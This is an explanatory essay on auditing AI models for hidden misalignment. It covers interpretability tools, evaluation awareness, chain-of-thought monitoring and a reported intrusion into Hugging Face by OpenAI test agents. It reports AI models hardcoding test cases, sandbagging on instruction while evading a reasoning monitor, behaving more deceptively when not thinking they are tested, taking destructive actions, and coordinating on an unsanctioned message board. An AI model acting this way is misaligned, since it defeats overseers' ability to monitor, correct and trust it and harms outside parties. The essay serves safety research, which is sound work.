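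A tool can also draw attention away from better methods. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They spotted a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those with chat alone. But they noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for those with chat alone.

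The third cause seems the hardest to remove. One model hardcodes test cases, meaning it writes code that returns the expected results of known tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This is an excellent clue for someone who already knows the behaviour, but the investigators mostly responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Checking whether a clue fits a given behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour, which is also why people could do well in the image studies when they chose a planted trigger from eight options.

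These results don't show that features are useless to auditors in general. A more capable investigator might make better use of them, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. The autoencoder may also have lacked features for the behaviours being audited. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released it for the ordinary Llama model in January 2025, before AuditBench's training added those behaviours.

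However, behaviours planted by narrow training may be unusually easy to find inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that such training changes only a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. In that work, an agent that compared activations from before and after the training inferred what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. Developers could use this method because they have copies of their models from before each stage of training. It would probably work less well for a goal that emerged gradually, since no single comparison would isolate it.

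### White-box evidence before a release

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. Anthropic's system cards also include evidence from inside the model. For the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its researchers looked for representations of evaluation awareness, which means treating a situation as a test. They also suppressed these representations and examined how the model's behaviour changed. In the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools.

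Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the company's methods, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to find which features had a causal effect. This is the oldest method for making saliency maps, applied to feature strength instead of pixel brightness.

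A name like "guilt and shame" describes the text that activates a feature. The feature could be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because it is processing a story about someone else's wrongdoing. This ambiguity matters for a finding about Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The company lists the actions among its behavioural test results. The internal evidence is relevant to whether the model made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule, which is hard to tell from the action alone.

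Interventions on evaluation awareness are more directly relevant to deceptive alignment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't mention this. An auditor who counts only the model's remarks about being tested would therefore underestimate how often it recognizes a test.

Auditors can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested to try to observe what it does when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Anthropic found that this increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, than in any earlier model. The company called the result moderately concerning but still released the model. An ordinary behavioural test could easily have missed this change. But suppressing a representation can also disturb other computations, so the model may behave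 badly because it is damaged. Auditors can check for this by suppressing unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether deception rises as much.

### When the auditor reads the model's reasoning

The findings in the alignment and monitorability sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from the model's behaviour and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work and had another model flag anything that looked misaligned. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

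Some of this improvement might come from Astra being better at recognising tests. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested, and serious flags were still about 57 per cent less common for Astra. This check can't rule out awareness that the model doesn't express.

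Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute had similar difficulty interpreting harmful behaviour. In simulated security exercises, Astra took harmful actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this had influenced the model. An intervention like Anthropic's might help to determine this.

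A chain of thought is far easier to read than millions of features, and in OpenAI's experiments, monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only the model's actions. But a model can learn to control what it writes. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9 per cent of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

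In another experiment, OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate failures and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment measures what Astra can do when instructed, and isn't evidence that it underperforms without being told to.

Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without written reasoning. The institute estimates that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with problems that take a person less than 4 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Astra still needs written reasoning for harder problems. When OpenAI had it solve such problems secretly during other work, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected this.

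OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. It is investigating several alternatives, including activation monitoring, which checks a model's internals for warning signs while the model is working.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent investigation, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

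Hugging Face's own security alarms revealed the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the activity had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's forensic staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then spent six days at OpenAI independently investigating what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

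Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone used the models' internals to notice the intrusion or trace it to OpenAI, though the record doesn't firmly rule that out. The agents had left a readable record of their actions and messages, so the main difficulty was reading it in time. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra models use tools, including tests and training.

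We can learn little about deceptive alignment from this case, because an auditor didn't need to uncover a hidden goal to see that something was wrong. Internal tools might be more useful for explaining the incident. METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Comparing activations before and after a training run might help answer the first question. Logs can't settle the second because they cover only what happened, so investigators would have to test the models in new situations or understand what drove them.

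### How reliable an internal check could become

Amodei argues that a model's behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would diagnose a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with MRI.

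In 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. AuditBench suggests that a large gap remains, since its white-box tools succeeded in fewer than half of the runs on average, even on the class of models where they helped most. Amodei's plan to treat and rescan a model shares a weakness with Olah's mulligan, because it favours faults that the scan can't show.

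Neel Nanda once accepted the argument that only a model's internals can reveal deception, but in 2025 he argued against it. He grants that a deceptive model can produce whatever behaviour its examiners want to see, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he thinks people who make this argument are comparing the known flaws of behavioural tests with an ideal version of interpretability. Actual tools leave part of the model's activity unexplained and make errors even when the model isn't hiding anything. He doubts that either approach will become highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. One meaning he suggests for "highly reliable" is a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

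He would still use interpretability as one method among several, because it might catch faults that the others miss. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of faults and interpretability tools miss 60 per cent. If the misses are independent, only $0.4 \times 0.6 = 24$ per cent of faults go undetected. If the interpretability tools catch only faults that the tests also find, 40 per cent still go undetected. Catching 99.9 per cent of faults would take about ten independent methods that each catch half, since $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$.

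AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that white-box and black-box tools miss things independently. Models with stronger concealment training resisted both white-box tools and most black-box ones. This may be because an investigator that finds a suspicious feature still has to confirm it by questioning the model. If so, better ways to test a lead without the model's cooperation, such as switching the feature off, would make the two kinds of evidence more independent.

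Nanda also thought that reading the chain of thought was an easier first step than interpretability, partly because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its reasoning. The results for Astra support this for hard problems, but they also show that models can do a growing set of tasks without writing down their reasoning. As that set grows, monitors lose a source of evidence, and the case for interpretability becomes stronger even if its tools have not improved.

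He makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do safety research. They might find better methods or inspect every feature of a model in detail. Developers would then have to decide how far to trust the models doing the inspection.
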